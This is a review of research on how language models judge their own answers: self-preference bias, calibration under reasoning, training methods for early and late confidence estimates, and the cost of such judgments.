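When GPT-5 rated its own code, the ratings of wrong patches rose more than those of right ones, so the two became harder to tell apart. An equal rise in every rating would have left the AUROC unchanged. The MMLU data are consistent with this, since some wrong options that received a confidence near 0 in the user's turn received up to 60% in the assistant's. However, an AUROC of 0.99 is unusually high for judging code, so the drop might be smaller or larger where the judgment is harder.

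These results suggest that moving an answer to the user's turn also works as a remedy when the model generated the answer. Telling a model in words that it had written the patch made hardly any difference, but placing the patch in one of the model's own turns made a large difference. The change from "the answer" to "your answer" is therefore unlikely to explain much of the effect on MMLU.

The bias was much weaker, or absent, when the text in the assistant's turn came from another model or a person. This seems to conflict with the MMLU result, where assigned answers produced a large effect. One possible reason is that a patch has a style that could reveal another author, while an MMLU answer is only a single letter. If so, testing a model on stored answers from elsewhere will often make it look like a better judge of its own work than it is. Khullar and colleagues warn developers about this.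 They also found that giving reasoning models more room to think did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Recognising one's own text

The bias can depend on real authorship only if the model has some way to tell that it wrote the text. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a memory test from psychology to test how well models can do this. In some word pairs the user supplied the second word, and in others the model made it up. The model then had to identify the source of the second word.

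When asked straight after each pair whether a word was their own or the user's, all six models identified every one of their own words, which were still in plain view. When asked only after a whole block of pairs, they correctly identified 47.6% of their own words and 66.4% of the user's. Most of that difference reflects a tendency to reply that the word came from the user. Accuracy averaged about 57% across both kinds of word, where guessing would get 50%. The models' confidence in these later replies was unrelated to accuracy after accounting for other factors.

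A single word offers fewer clues to its author than longer text does. Khullar and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Panickssery and colleagues that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and that this ability was linked to preferring it. They also cite an explanation from Wataoka and colleagues that models give higher scores to text they find predictable, and that their own text is predictable to them. On this account, familiarity can raise a model's score for its own text even if the model does not recognise itself as the author, much as a familiar question can raise a person's feeling of knowing.

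Preferring one's own text is not always a mistake, since a strong model may choose its own answer over a weaker model's because it is better. Khullar and colleagues therefore distinguish self-preference, a choice between different texts, from a change in the rating of one text when only its apparent author changes. A study they cite, by Chen and colleagues, used questions with checkable answers and found that self-preference caused evaluation errors disproportionately often when the model was wrong.

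### The same knowledge on both sides

Changing the label on a wrong answer cannot help if the model rates the answer as likely to be true under any label. Gemma 2 9B gave a high P(True) to "BMW", its wrong answer to the Volvo B58 question. The same knowledge that produced the answer also supported it when the model checked.

The 2022 result people most often connect with this problem is weaker evidence than it seems. Kadavath and colleagues found that smaller models' answers are easier to judge, so the largest model had the most trouble judging its own.

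But the pattern held for judges of every size, so the smallest model's own answers were the easiest for it to judge. If judging were hard mainly because the judge shares the author's knowledge, the smallest model should have had the most trouble with its own answers. A simpler explanation is that small models make cruder mistakes, which are easier for any judge to spot. Larger models were also better judges, even of their own answers, so their better judgment outweighed the greater plausibility of their mistakes.

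Tan and colleagues provide better evidence for shared knowledge. Adding a second model to their probe improved its detection of self-consistent errors, although some of the gain came from the second model's greater knowledge. A second model from the same family may also be less independent than it appears, since Spiliopoulou and colleagues, cited by Khullar and colleagues, found that models favour the output of similar models as well as their own.

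### Holding to a first choice

Own-answer bias can also affect what a model does next, such as whether it changes its answer when someone disagrees. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* by making the model forget its answer, which would be impossible to do with people.

Gemma 3 12B first chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers calculated its confidence from the probabilities of the two options. In a second prompt, the model saw either its first answer or "xx" in its place. It also received advice from a fictitious second model. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or gave no answer, and came with a stated accuracy of 50% to 100%. Gemma then made a final choice.

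The model changed its mind in 32.5% of cases when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when the answer was visible. Seeing the answer raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21, although the answer contained no new information. The model never changed its mind when it could see its answer and received either no advice or advice that agreed with that answer.

The researchers compared the model's final confidence with that of an ideal judge, which combines the first confidence p with advice of accuracy a. If the advice disagrees, the ideal confidence in the first answer is:

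p(1 − a) ÷ [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

A model that starts at 0.80 and hears disagreement from an adviser with 70% accuracy should drop to 0.24 ÷ 0.38 = 0.63, so it should keep its answer. The average differences between the model's confidence and the ideal were:

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | −0.30 | +0.09 |

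With the answer hidden, the model reacted too strongly to disagreement. Its confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. A drop of that size would take the model in the example from 0.80 to 0.37, making it switch. Unless its first confidence was above about 0.77, the model tended to switch even when its adviser was right only half the time on a two-option question, which is no better than guessing. With the answer visible, two errors, the extra confidence and the overreaction, roughly cancelled out, leaving the model close to the ideal.

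Three further experiments narrowed down the cause of the bias. On a very easy task, picking the even number out of two, the model usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its own, so it was not simply copying its earlier reply. The bias was about as strong with invented cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt, so it does not come from trusting text in the prompt over stored knowledge. The bias vanished when the researchers told the model that the visible answer came from another model. In that case, it changed its mind 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

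In this last experiment, a plain statement about authorship had a large effect, whereas Khullar and colleagues found that such statements did very little. The two results are compatible if a statement can remove the advantage an answer gets from its place in the conversation but cannot give that advantage to an answer that lacks it. No experiment has tested this directly. The studies also differed in that one measured a rating and the other a final choice.

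The "own" label can also make models more likely to abandon their first answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) gave seven models a counterargument to their answers, either without a source or described as the model's own earlier reasoning. On average, the models abandoned their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when the counterargument was described as their own. All seven showed an increase, although it was only 0.5 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.9 for Gemma 4 26B. A tendency to give extra weight to anything labelled as the model's own can explain this result and most of those above, whereas a tendency to defend the first answer cannot explain this one.

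### Confidence or commitment

If a model favours answers it has already given, its stated confidence may partly measure how firmly it will stand by an answer. Kumaran (2026) tested this in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* by having eight models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose either to give it to a user or to reply "I don't know". The models did not know about this choice when they stated their confidence.

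Each confidence score then had two AUROCs, one for predicting whether the answer was right and one for predicting whether the model would give it. Over 46 combinations of model, question set and prompt, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for predicting the model's choice than for predicting correctness. For the answer's token probabilities, the average difference was about zero. In the four models that did not reason first, token probabilities also predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. Most of these questions were multiple choice, which avoids one answer having many wordings.

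A gap of this kind can arise even if stated confidence contains only a belief about correctness. If a model withheld every answer whose confidence was below 0.6, its confidence would predict its choices perfectly, however well or badly it predicted the truth. Kumaran therefore removed from stated confidence the part that token probabilities could account for. In the models that did not reason first, the remainder still predicted the choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

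The remainder therefore gives no information about whether the answer is right. It could reflect a readiness to commit to the answer, as Kumaran argues, or an unfounded belief that the answer is correct, which would lead to the same choices. Either would equally mislead someone relying on the number. The argument also uses token probabilities to measure the model's evidence, which works less well for reasoning models. In four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two in reasoning models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

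Kumaran also trained probes on Gemma 4 31B's activations, before the model learned that it would have to choose. Their AUROCs were:

| Probe predicts | At the end of the question | Just after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer is right | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Whether the model will later give it | 0.68 | 0.94 |

Producing an answer therefore added some information about correctness and much more about whether the model would stand by it. The two probes found almost perpendicular directions, so activations could change along one without changing along the other. Kumaran took a direction associated with low stated confidence and removed the part it shared with token probability. Shifting the model's activations in the remaining direction made the model withhold more answers. This suggests that the signal influences the choice to withhold an answer and isn't merely correlated with it.

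### The effect on comparing before with after

Shared knowledge affects judgments made both before and after answering. A mistaken belief that makes "BMW" look right can also make the model judge, from the question alone, that it knows the answer. This limits how much answering can improve the judgment, but it does not clearly favour judging before or after. Labelling an answer as the model's own affects only the later judgment, because before answering there is no answer to label. A study that asks for confidence straight after the model's own reply therefore measures the improvement from seeing an answer minus the harm from the bias.

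Adding the same amount b to every forecast of a calibrated judge worsens its Brier score by b². The average effect on P(True) on MMLU, 0.158, would raise the score by 0.025. In Kale's experiments, answering first improved the Brier score by about 0.005 on trivia, and on maths by 0.036 for GPT-5.4 and 0.091 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An increase of 0.025 could therefore be several times the gain on trivia, but it would leave most of Claude Sonnet 4.6's gain on maths. The same bias does more harm to a judge that is already overconfident. If its forecasts start 0.10 too high, the bias raises its score by 0.057.

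This bias may also reduce discrimination. On code, rating a patch in the conversation that produced it lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.10, while on factual questions, judging after answering typically raises it by 0.04 to 0.06. The tasks are too different to subtract one figure from the other, but the results show that the bias can be large enough to hide the benefit of judging after answering.

The bias's effect on the earlier comparisons depends on where each prompt put the answer. Kale asked for the later confidence estimate in a separate request, which avoids most of the bias if the answer appeared in the user's turn. Finlay and colleagues' models gave both estimates in the same response, the setup in which the bias on code was strongest. Even so, the larger model's average confidence on TriviaQA fell after it answered. Those models had been trained with rewards for accurate confidence,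 so such training may offset some of the bias.

A cleaner comparison would ask for three judgments on the same questions, one before answering, one after answering with the answer in the model's own turn, and one after answering with the same answer in the user's turn. Comparing the first and last would show how much seeing the answer helps, and comparing the last two would show how much judgment suffers when the answer is labeled as the model's own. This could also help explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 became worse at judging its performance on logic puzzles after answering. If its Brier score were still worse than before answering when the answer was in the user's turn, the label would not be the main cause.

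## Does reasoning first make stated confidence more reliable?

A model that writes out its reasoning can state its confidence at any point along the way. There are four main moments to ask, and each offers different evidence:

| When the model gives its confidence | What it can go on |
|---|---|
| Before reasoning | The question |
| During reasoning | The question and the steps so far, including any hesitation or contradiction |
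| After reasoning, before the answer | The whole chain of thought |
| After the answer | The chain of thought and the answer |

In practice, the last two moments are often the same, because models tend to state a conclusion while reasoning and then repeat it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that in 56% of 1,557 answers to logic questions, the correct conclusion appeared before the final-answer line the prompt had asked for. A confidence score taken just before that line would often be a judgment of an answer already given rather than a prediction.

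### Training an early and a late estimate together

CALIBER, the method that Finlay and colleagues developed at Cohere Labs, asks for an early estimate at the first of these moments and a late one at the last. Each of the model's 32 training attempts at a question earns a reward with four parts:

reward = accuracy + format + [1 − (early − p̂)²] + [1 − (late − c)²]

Accuracy is 1 for a right answer, and format is 1 if the response has all the required parts. The reward compares the early estimate with p̂, the share of the 32 attempts that succeed, and the late estimate with c, which is 1 if this attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. If 24 of the 32 attempts succeed, p̂ is 0.75, and a response with an early estimate of 0.6 and a late one of 0.9 earns 3.97 if it is right and 2.17 if it is wrong.

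Adding the parts of the reward together gives training little signal for improving the early estimate. In this example, being right instead of wrong changes the reward by 1.80, while correcting the early estimate from 0.6 to 0.75 would change it by only 0.02. When the researchers trained everything at once, the early estimates collapsed to a few values and never recovered. They therefore trained the early estimate alone for the first 400 of 500 steps with the 7-billion-parameter model, and for the first 100 of 500 with the 30-billion-parameter one. CoCA avoids this problem by applying each reward only to its own part of the response.

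The results below compare CALIBER's late estimate with methods that ask for a single estimate. On maths problems like those in training, the smaller model had an ECE of 0.028, 52.5% lower than the best rival's 0.059. But the rival's error was already small, and the overall improvement was modest. The Brier score was 0.130 against the best rival's 0.136, and the AUROC was 0.806 against 0.793. The researchers used the same test problems to choose which version of each model to report, which probably makes every method look slightly better than it is.

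Most of CALIBER's advantage disappeared at 30 billion parameters. Its ECE was 0.022, compared with 0.027 for the best informative competing method. RLCR, which trains only a late estimate, did slightly better than CALIBER on Brier score (0.110 against 0.115) and AUROC (0.807 against 0.797).

The researchers then tested the models on subjects they had not trained on. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions with four options. In each cell, the first figure is for the best rival on that measure and the second is for CALIBER:

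| Questions | 7 billion: ECE | 7 billion: AUROC | 30 billion: ECE | 30 billion: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.127 → 0.093 | 0.622 → 0.585 | 0.090 → 0.025 | 0.733 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.121 → 0.082 | 0.840 → 0.809 | 0.119 → 0.111 | 0.868 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.464 → 0.296 | 0.669 → 0.669 | 0.374 → 0.399 | 0.683 → 0.673 |

CALIBER was better calibrated in five of the six comparisons, but it was no better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in any of them. Even the good calibration figures need careful interpretation. The smaller model got 38% of GPQA right and had a Brier score of 0.246, which is worse than the 0.236 it would have scored by always stating a confidence of 0.38.

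On TriviaQA, the rival method with the best AUROC at both sizes trains the late estimate towards p̂, which is the same for every attempt at a question. So a model can rank its answers well without learning from the outcome of individual attempts, presumably because the ranking depends mostly on which questions are hard.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets, training the early estimate towards c and the late one towards p̂. On unfamiliar subjects, this raised the ECE for both model sizes, for example from 0.111 to 0.256 for the larger model on TriviaQA. On the maths problems, it slightly lowered the smaller model's ECE, from 0.028 to 0.024. Most of the harm probably comes from the late estimate. The average of c over many attempts is p̂, so c is a noisier target for the early estimate but leads to the same ideal value. But a late estimate trained towards p̂ learns to ignore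 how the attempt went.

### What the gap between the estimates shows

Finlay and colleagues suggest using the difference between the two estimates to see how reasoning changed the model's confidence on a question. In one problem, a single person catches the flu, 196 people have it after two rounds of infection, and the task is to find how many people each person infected per round. The smaller model gave an early estimate of 0.80. It then set up 1 + x + x² = 196, found that x was about 13.5, and noticed that this was not a whole number, a contradiction that was not apparent from the question. It answered 14 and lowered its confidence to 0.30. (If the first person goes on infecting others in the second round, the equation is (1 + x)² = 196, and the answer is 13.)

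For the larger model, the gap says much less. These are its average estimates for right and wrong answers:

| Questions | Share right | Early: right | Early: wrong | Late: right | Late: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 82% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| GPQA | 58% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA | 57% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| SimpleQA | 5% | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

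The larger model's early estimate stayed around 0.9 whether it got 82% or 5% of the questions right, so the gap between its early and late estimates adds almost no information to the late estimate alone. The smaller model's early estimates were more useful. On maths, they averaged 0.79 for right answers and 0.63 for wrong ones, and on SimpleQA they averaged 0.43 and 0.37. The models may differ because the larger one was trained on the early estimate for less time, but the researchers did not test this.

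### Predicting success partway through

If a model's confidence early in its reasoning were informative, a system could stop bad attempts before they finished. The looped-model study tested this on Ouro-RLTT, which has 2.6 billion parameters and passes each token through the same 48 layers four times. The questions were logic puzzles that gave a few facts and rules and asked whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning, about 35 words, and left out attempts that had already stated an answer. A probe on the model's activations predicted whether the eventual answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to those 48 tokens.

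Much of this advantage disappeared in a second test that accounted for question difficulty. On 1,164 new puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.683, compared with 0.681 for a baseline that combined the token probabilities with six facts about each question, such as its length and the number of steps in the proof. Combining everything gave 0.734, but the confidence interval for the improvement just included zero. One of the six facts was the correct option, which a real system wouldn't know for a new question, so the baseline was stronger than it would be in practice.

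When the researcher paired a right and a wrong attempt at the same puzzle, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of pairs. A simple classifier based on the words in the same 48 tokens reached 75%, so the signal was in the visible text as well as the activations. That signal may have been haste, since the wrong attempt reached its final answer first in 78% of all pairs. The probe picked the right attempt in 76% of those pairs but only 52% of the others. On school-level maths problems, the probe scored 53%, which was indistinguishable from chance.

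### How training changes when confidence is useful

The best moment to read confidence also depends on how developers taught the model to reason. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B on the same maths problems in three ways:

- supervised fine-tuning, on chains of thought that a stronger model had written and that ended in the right answer
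- reinforcement learning, with a reward for right answers
- on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own attempts and training moves its probabilities for each token towards a stronger model's

Their confidence score is not one that the model states. It measures how sharply the model favours one next token over the others:

score = −(1/k) × Σ ln p

The sum runs over the k likeliest next tokens. With two candidates at 0.98 and 0.01, the score is 2.31, and with two at 0.5 each it is 0.69. Before reasoning, the researchers used the score of the first token to predict whether a majority vote over many attempts would solve the problem. After reasoning, they averaged the score over each attempt and held a vote among only the most confident 10%. The averages over four sets of competition and other maths problems were:

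| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy: vote of all attempts | Accuracy: vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The distilled model had the best score before reasoning, and the reinforcement-learning model had the best score afterwards. The AUROC of 0.320 means that the reinforcement-learning model's first token tended to be more certain on problems the model later failed. On MATH500, the largest of the four sets, its AUROC was 0.255. Reversing the ranking would give 0.745, about as good as the distilled model's 0.734. The score was therefore informative, but discovering that the ranking was reversed would require marked examples. The first token's certainty may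 also depend more on how a model usually opens its solutions than on the problem.

During reasoning, the score worked best for the model with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers stopped and discarded attempts whose score fell below a threshold. When this reduced token use to 30% of the full amount, accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 18.8% to 26.9%. For the reinforcement-learning model, the same reduction raised accuracy only from 21.6% to 22.9%.

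The scores of right and wrong attempts also diverged at different points in the two models. With reinforcement learning, they looked the same at first and separated once the model had committed to an approach. With distillation, right attempts scored higher early on, but wrong ones later overtook them. Li, Du and colleagues therefore used only the last 40% of each attempt from the reinforcement-learning model, and a vote among its most confident 5% of attempts reached 63.5%, 6.1 points above a vote among all attempts. Using only the first 60% of each attempt from the distilled model also helped, but the results were still below those of a plain vote.

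The researchers chose these portions using results on AIME 2024, one of the four test sets, although the gain came mainly from AIME 2025. The study covers only one small model and only maths. It measures how concentrated the model's token probabilities are at each stage, which may differ from the confidence the model would state.

### Studies that seem to disagree

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, report that reasoning makes stated confidence more reliable. They compared six reasoning models, all with about 32 billion parameters, with ordinary chat models built on the same base models. Each model worked through a question, considered its confidence, and chose one of ten bands from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The reasoning models had a better ECE, Brier score and AUROC in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, for example, GLM-Z1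 had an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.777, compared with 0.084 and 0.675 for GLM-4, although their accuracies were similar (82% and 81%).

The paper reports identical results for Qwen3 and QwQ, two different reasoning models, on every question set, so at least one of the two rows must be a mistake. It is unclear which, so all 12 comparisons involving these models are in doubt.

The same paper has better evidence from experiments that keep the model fixed. When Yoon and colleagues put three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning in GLM-4's prompt, its ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.796, while its accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. They also interrupted models after each tenth of their reasoning and asked for an answer and a confidence. The reasoning models' confidence generally became more reliable as they reasoned further. The chat models' confidence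 did not improve consistently and sometimes became less reliable.

Two other studies reached the opposite conclusion about longer reasoning. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On GPQA, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points compared with low effort. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by more.

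Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these is zero, so the ECE equals the average confidence. From low to high effort, average confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. This result exaggerates the problem, because even an ideal judge would usually become more confident after further checks left its answer unchanged, and the researchers kept only the wrong answers. The rise in ECE across all of SimpleQA does not have this weakness.

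*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) tested how well Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could guess experts' confidence in a statement. The model was given 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which labels its findings as low, medium, high or very high confidence, and had to guess the missing label. As its limit on reasoning rose from 0 to 384 tokens, its average guess went from 6% to 21.3% too high. On a similar task about whether substances cause cancer, its average guess went from 15.6% to 35.6% too high with 320 tokens.

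Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a little reasoning, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576 tokens. With 300 statements, differences of a few points could be noise. Letting the model search the web raised accuracy to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as evidence that access to information matters more than reasoning, but the model could have found the reports themselves, which print the label after each statement.

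These results conflict less than their titles suggest:

- **What the confidence is about.** Yoon's and Mei's models judged their own answers. Gemini judged how sure climate scientists were, and a model could overrate that while knowing its own limits perfectly well.
- **How much reasoning the comparison adds.** Yoon and colleagues mostly compared extended reasoning with little or none, while Mei and colleagues compared more with less. When Yoon and colleagues forced models to continue by adding "Wait" to the end of their reasoning, calibration did not reliably improve, which fits Mei's result.
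- **Whether reasoning can find anything new.** A GPQA question often contains enough to work out or check the answer. On SimpleQA, a model that has not stored an obscure fact cannot derive it, so further reasoning mostly adds text. The gain that Kale found for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on maths also fits this explanation.

On TriviaQA, reasoning made stated confidence more reliable even when accuracy barely changed, so higher accuracy can't be the only explanation. Even when reasoning doesn't lead a model to a better answer, it may reveal how easily the model recalls its current one, or how many others seem plausible.

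How a model is trained also matters. The models that Finlay and colleagues trained without any reward for accurate confidence were badly overconfident even though they reasoned first, as was Damani and colleagues' model. On GPQA, this training raised the smaller model's ECE from 0.419 to 0.609, and its AUROC was 0.503, no better than chance. Reasoning gives a model evidence about its answer, but this kind of training does not teach it to state confidence that reflects that evidence.

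### How an argument can raise confidence in a wrong answer

Suppose a model has settled on an answer and then writes an argument for it. How much the argument should raise its confidence depends on how often the model would write one as convincing for a wrong answer. If p is the confidence beforehand, a is the chance of such an argument when the answer is right, and b is the chance when it is wrong, the new confidence should be:

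p × a ÷ [p × a + (1 − p) × b]

A fluent model can argue for almost anything, so it might produce a convincing argument 95% of the time when its answer is right and 90% of the time when its answer is wrong. If its confidence starts at 50%, the argument should then raise it only to 51%. A model that assumes it would produce such an argument for only 30% of wrong answers would go up to 76%. It would be counting the argument as independent support, even though the same belief produced both the argument and the answer. A contradiction, such as a calculation that gives a fractional number of people, is much stronger evidence because it turns up far more often when something has gone wrong.

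Yoon and colleagues tested something close to this by editing the reasoning of one model, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They had GPT-4.1 remove every detour, such as alternatives the model had considered and steps it had taken back, and keep only what supported the final answer. They then asked the model for its answer and confidence again. The results on TriviaQA were:

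| Reasoning the model saw | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73% | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the discussion of its own confidence | 72% | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 73% | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without detours | 73% | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 70% | 0.150 | 0.689 |

With a one-sided argument, the model was about as badly calibrated as with no reasoning, because it lost the detours that had indicated how strong the rival answers were. Its accuracy did not change. On a second set of factual questions, where it was right half the time, the ECE rose from 0.195 to 0.341. Calibration errors that large almost certainly come from overconfidence, since the model rarely stated a confidence below 55%.

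Removing the hedging phrases made the model overconfident but better at ranking its answers, because it now almost always stated either 95% or 65% confidence, and its 95% answers were usually right. Asking the model to discuss its own confidence made little difference compared with letting it explore the question.

A one-sided argument can also mislead a second reader. Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to the same model in a new conversation and asked how likely the answer was to be right. This removes the bias a model has toward an answer that appears in its own turn. When the request was neutral, average calibration got slightly worse. When they asked the model to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA. Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident when it reviewed its reasoning, and the share of its estimates between 90% and 95%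 nearly doubled.

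## What does each judgment cost, and when is it worth paying for?

The cost of a judgment depends mainly on how much the model has to write before the judgment is available. The access it needs also matters:

| Judgment | What the model writes first | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence before answering | A few tokens | Text |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it can answer | Nothing | Token probabilities |
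| Probe on the question | Nothing | Activations |
| Stated confidence after answering | The answer and a few tokens | Text |
| Answer-token probability, P(True) | The answer | Token probabilities |
| Probe on the answer | The answer | Activations |
| Sample agreement | Several answers | Text |

Li and colleagues counted the tokens that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote before its confidence was available. They compared CoCA, which states confidence first, with RLCR, which states it after one answer, and with a majority vote over several answers:

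| Method | Factual: tokens | Factual: AUROC | Factual: accuracy | Maths: tokens | Maths: AUROC | Maths: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA | 10 | 0.70 | 29% | 10 | 0.73 | 50% |
| RLCR | 122 | 0.67 | 25% | 840 | 0.85 | 49% |
| Majority vote | 1,685 | 0.75 | 33% | 9,549 | 0.80 | 54% |

On factual questions, CoCA ranked its answers slightly better than RLCR while using about a twelfth as many tokens. Voting did better than both, but it used about 170 times as many tokens as CoCA. Some of those tokens improved the answers, so it would be unfair to attribute them all to the judgment. On programming problems, CoCA had the best AUROC of the three (0.74, against 0.69 for voting and 0.67 for RLCR).

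CoCA was clearly weaker on maths, although the averages across all four test sets exaggerate the gap. Two of the sets have only 30 problems, and RLCR's AUROC of 1.00 on one of them depends on four right answers. On the two larger sets, the average AUROC was 0.76 for CoCA, 0.79 for RLCR and 0.82 for voting.

Differences in delay can be even larger. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* timed several methods on GSM8K with a 14-billion-parameter model. Internal Confidence, which is computed from the question alone, took 0.3 seconds per question. P(True) took 22.3 seconds, including the time to write an answer, and semantic entropy took 151.8 seconds. Their AUROCs were 0.67, 0.65 and 0.60, so the slower methods did no better on these problems.

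### The break-even point

An early judgment saves tokens only if the system acts on it. If the model answers every question anyway, the judgment just adds ten tokens.

Let A be the cost of an answer, c the cost of the check and s the share of questions that the check stops. Answering everything costs A per question. With the check, the cost is c + (1 − s) × A, so the check pays for itself when:

s × A > c

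Using Li and colleagues' figures, a ten-token check breaks even if it stops the model from answering 10/122, or about 8%, of factual questions. The threshold is about 5% for programming and 1.2% for maths, because the answers are longer. If the model reasons for 10,000 tokens, stopping one question in a thousand is enough. A probe that reads activations from the question adds almost no computation, since the model processes the question anyway. Asking for confidence in a separate request adds more computation than the ten tokens alone, because the model reads the question twice.

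These shares are easy to reach, but the formula ignores the right answers that the check prevents. Suppose a model would get 300 of 1,000 factual questions right. A check with an AUROC of about 0.70 might stop 320 of the 700 questions that the model would get wrong, along with 60 of the 300 that it would get right. Stopping 380 questions saves 46,360 tokens and the check costs 10,000, which leaves a saving of 36,360, or 30% of the original cost. Spread over the 60 lost answers, that is about 600 tokens each:

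tokens saved per right answer lost = (s × A − c) ÷ (s × q)

Here q is the share of stopped questions that the model would have got right, which is 60/380, or 16%. The check therefore saves the tokens of about five attempts for each right answer it loses. For most purposes a right answer is worth more than that, so saving tokens alone is a poor reason to leave a question unanswered. Better reasons are that the check also prevents 320 wrong answers, or that the system can do something more useful with the stopped questions.

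### Training an early score to imitate a later one

A more accurate early score would lose fewer right answers for the same saving. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* tries to produce one by training in two stages:

1. A late probe reads the activations after each answer and gives a probability, t, that the answer is right.
2. Another predictor reads the activations from before the answer and learns to reproduce t, by minimising the sum of (prediction − t)².

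Only the predictor from stage 2 runs when the system is in use, so it uses the same resources as any other question-only probe. According to Kale, judging after an answer uses 2.2 to 2.5 times as many. The ratio is far larger in Li and colleagues' comparison, so the saving depends heavily on answer length and on which resources are counted.

The average AUROCs over five open models were:

| Subject | Early probe, trained on right and wrong answers | Distilled predictor | Late probe |
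|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the distilled predictor recovers 58% of the gap between the early and late probes on facts, 72% on logic and 53% on maths. The paper reports 66%, 59% and 32%, which don't match its own averages. Those figures may be averages of percentages calculated separately for each model. Either way, the gap is modest, and the predictor recovers a useful part of it.

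The gain must come from a less noisy training target, since the method cannot add information that the early activations lack. Calibrated late scores average out to the question-only probability, so an ideal imitator would give the same number as an ideal question-only judge. Marking an answer right or wrong gives a target of 1 or 0, while the late probe might give 0.7 to an answer of a kind that is usually right.

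Kale also reports that the distilled predictor needs little data, since it was better calibrated than an early probe when both trained on only 25 examples. But the distilled predictor's targets came from a late probe trained on the full training set of roughly a thousand marked answers, so it benefited indirectly from many more marks than the early probe did.

Its probabilities transferred poorly to new questions. With 500 training examples, its average ECE was 0.19 on the kind of question it had trained on and 0.27 on a different question set in the same subject, where the early probe's was 0.31. Both did worse than always giving 0.5, which would have had an ECE of at most 0.15 because Kale had chosen the questions so that 35% to 65% of the answers in each set were right. Between subjects, such as from facts to maths, both methods had ECEs of 0.55 to 0.63, and neither was consistently better.

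### Whether to search for documents

A system can search for relevant passages and put them in the prompt before the model answers. Searching takes time and can replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, states that retrieval is useful when it removes more uncertainty than it adds.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *Know Before You Fetch*, measured both effects with two Qwen3 models. On TriviaQA, they supplied either passages from a small collection for each question, which usually contained the answer, or passages from an index of 3.5 million Wikipedia extracts:

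| Model and source | Accuracy, no passages | Accuracy, five passages | Wrong answers put right | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, small collections | 54.1% | 84.1% | 33.7% | 3.7% |
| 8 billion, Wikipedia | 54.1% | 55.5% | 14.7% | 13.2% |
| 32 billion, Wikipedia | 68.2% | 61.6% | 9.2% | 15.8% |

The last two columns are shares of all questions. Always searching Wikipedia barely helped the smaller model and made the larger one worse.

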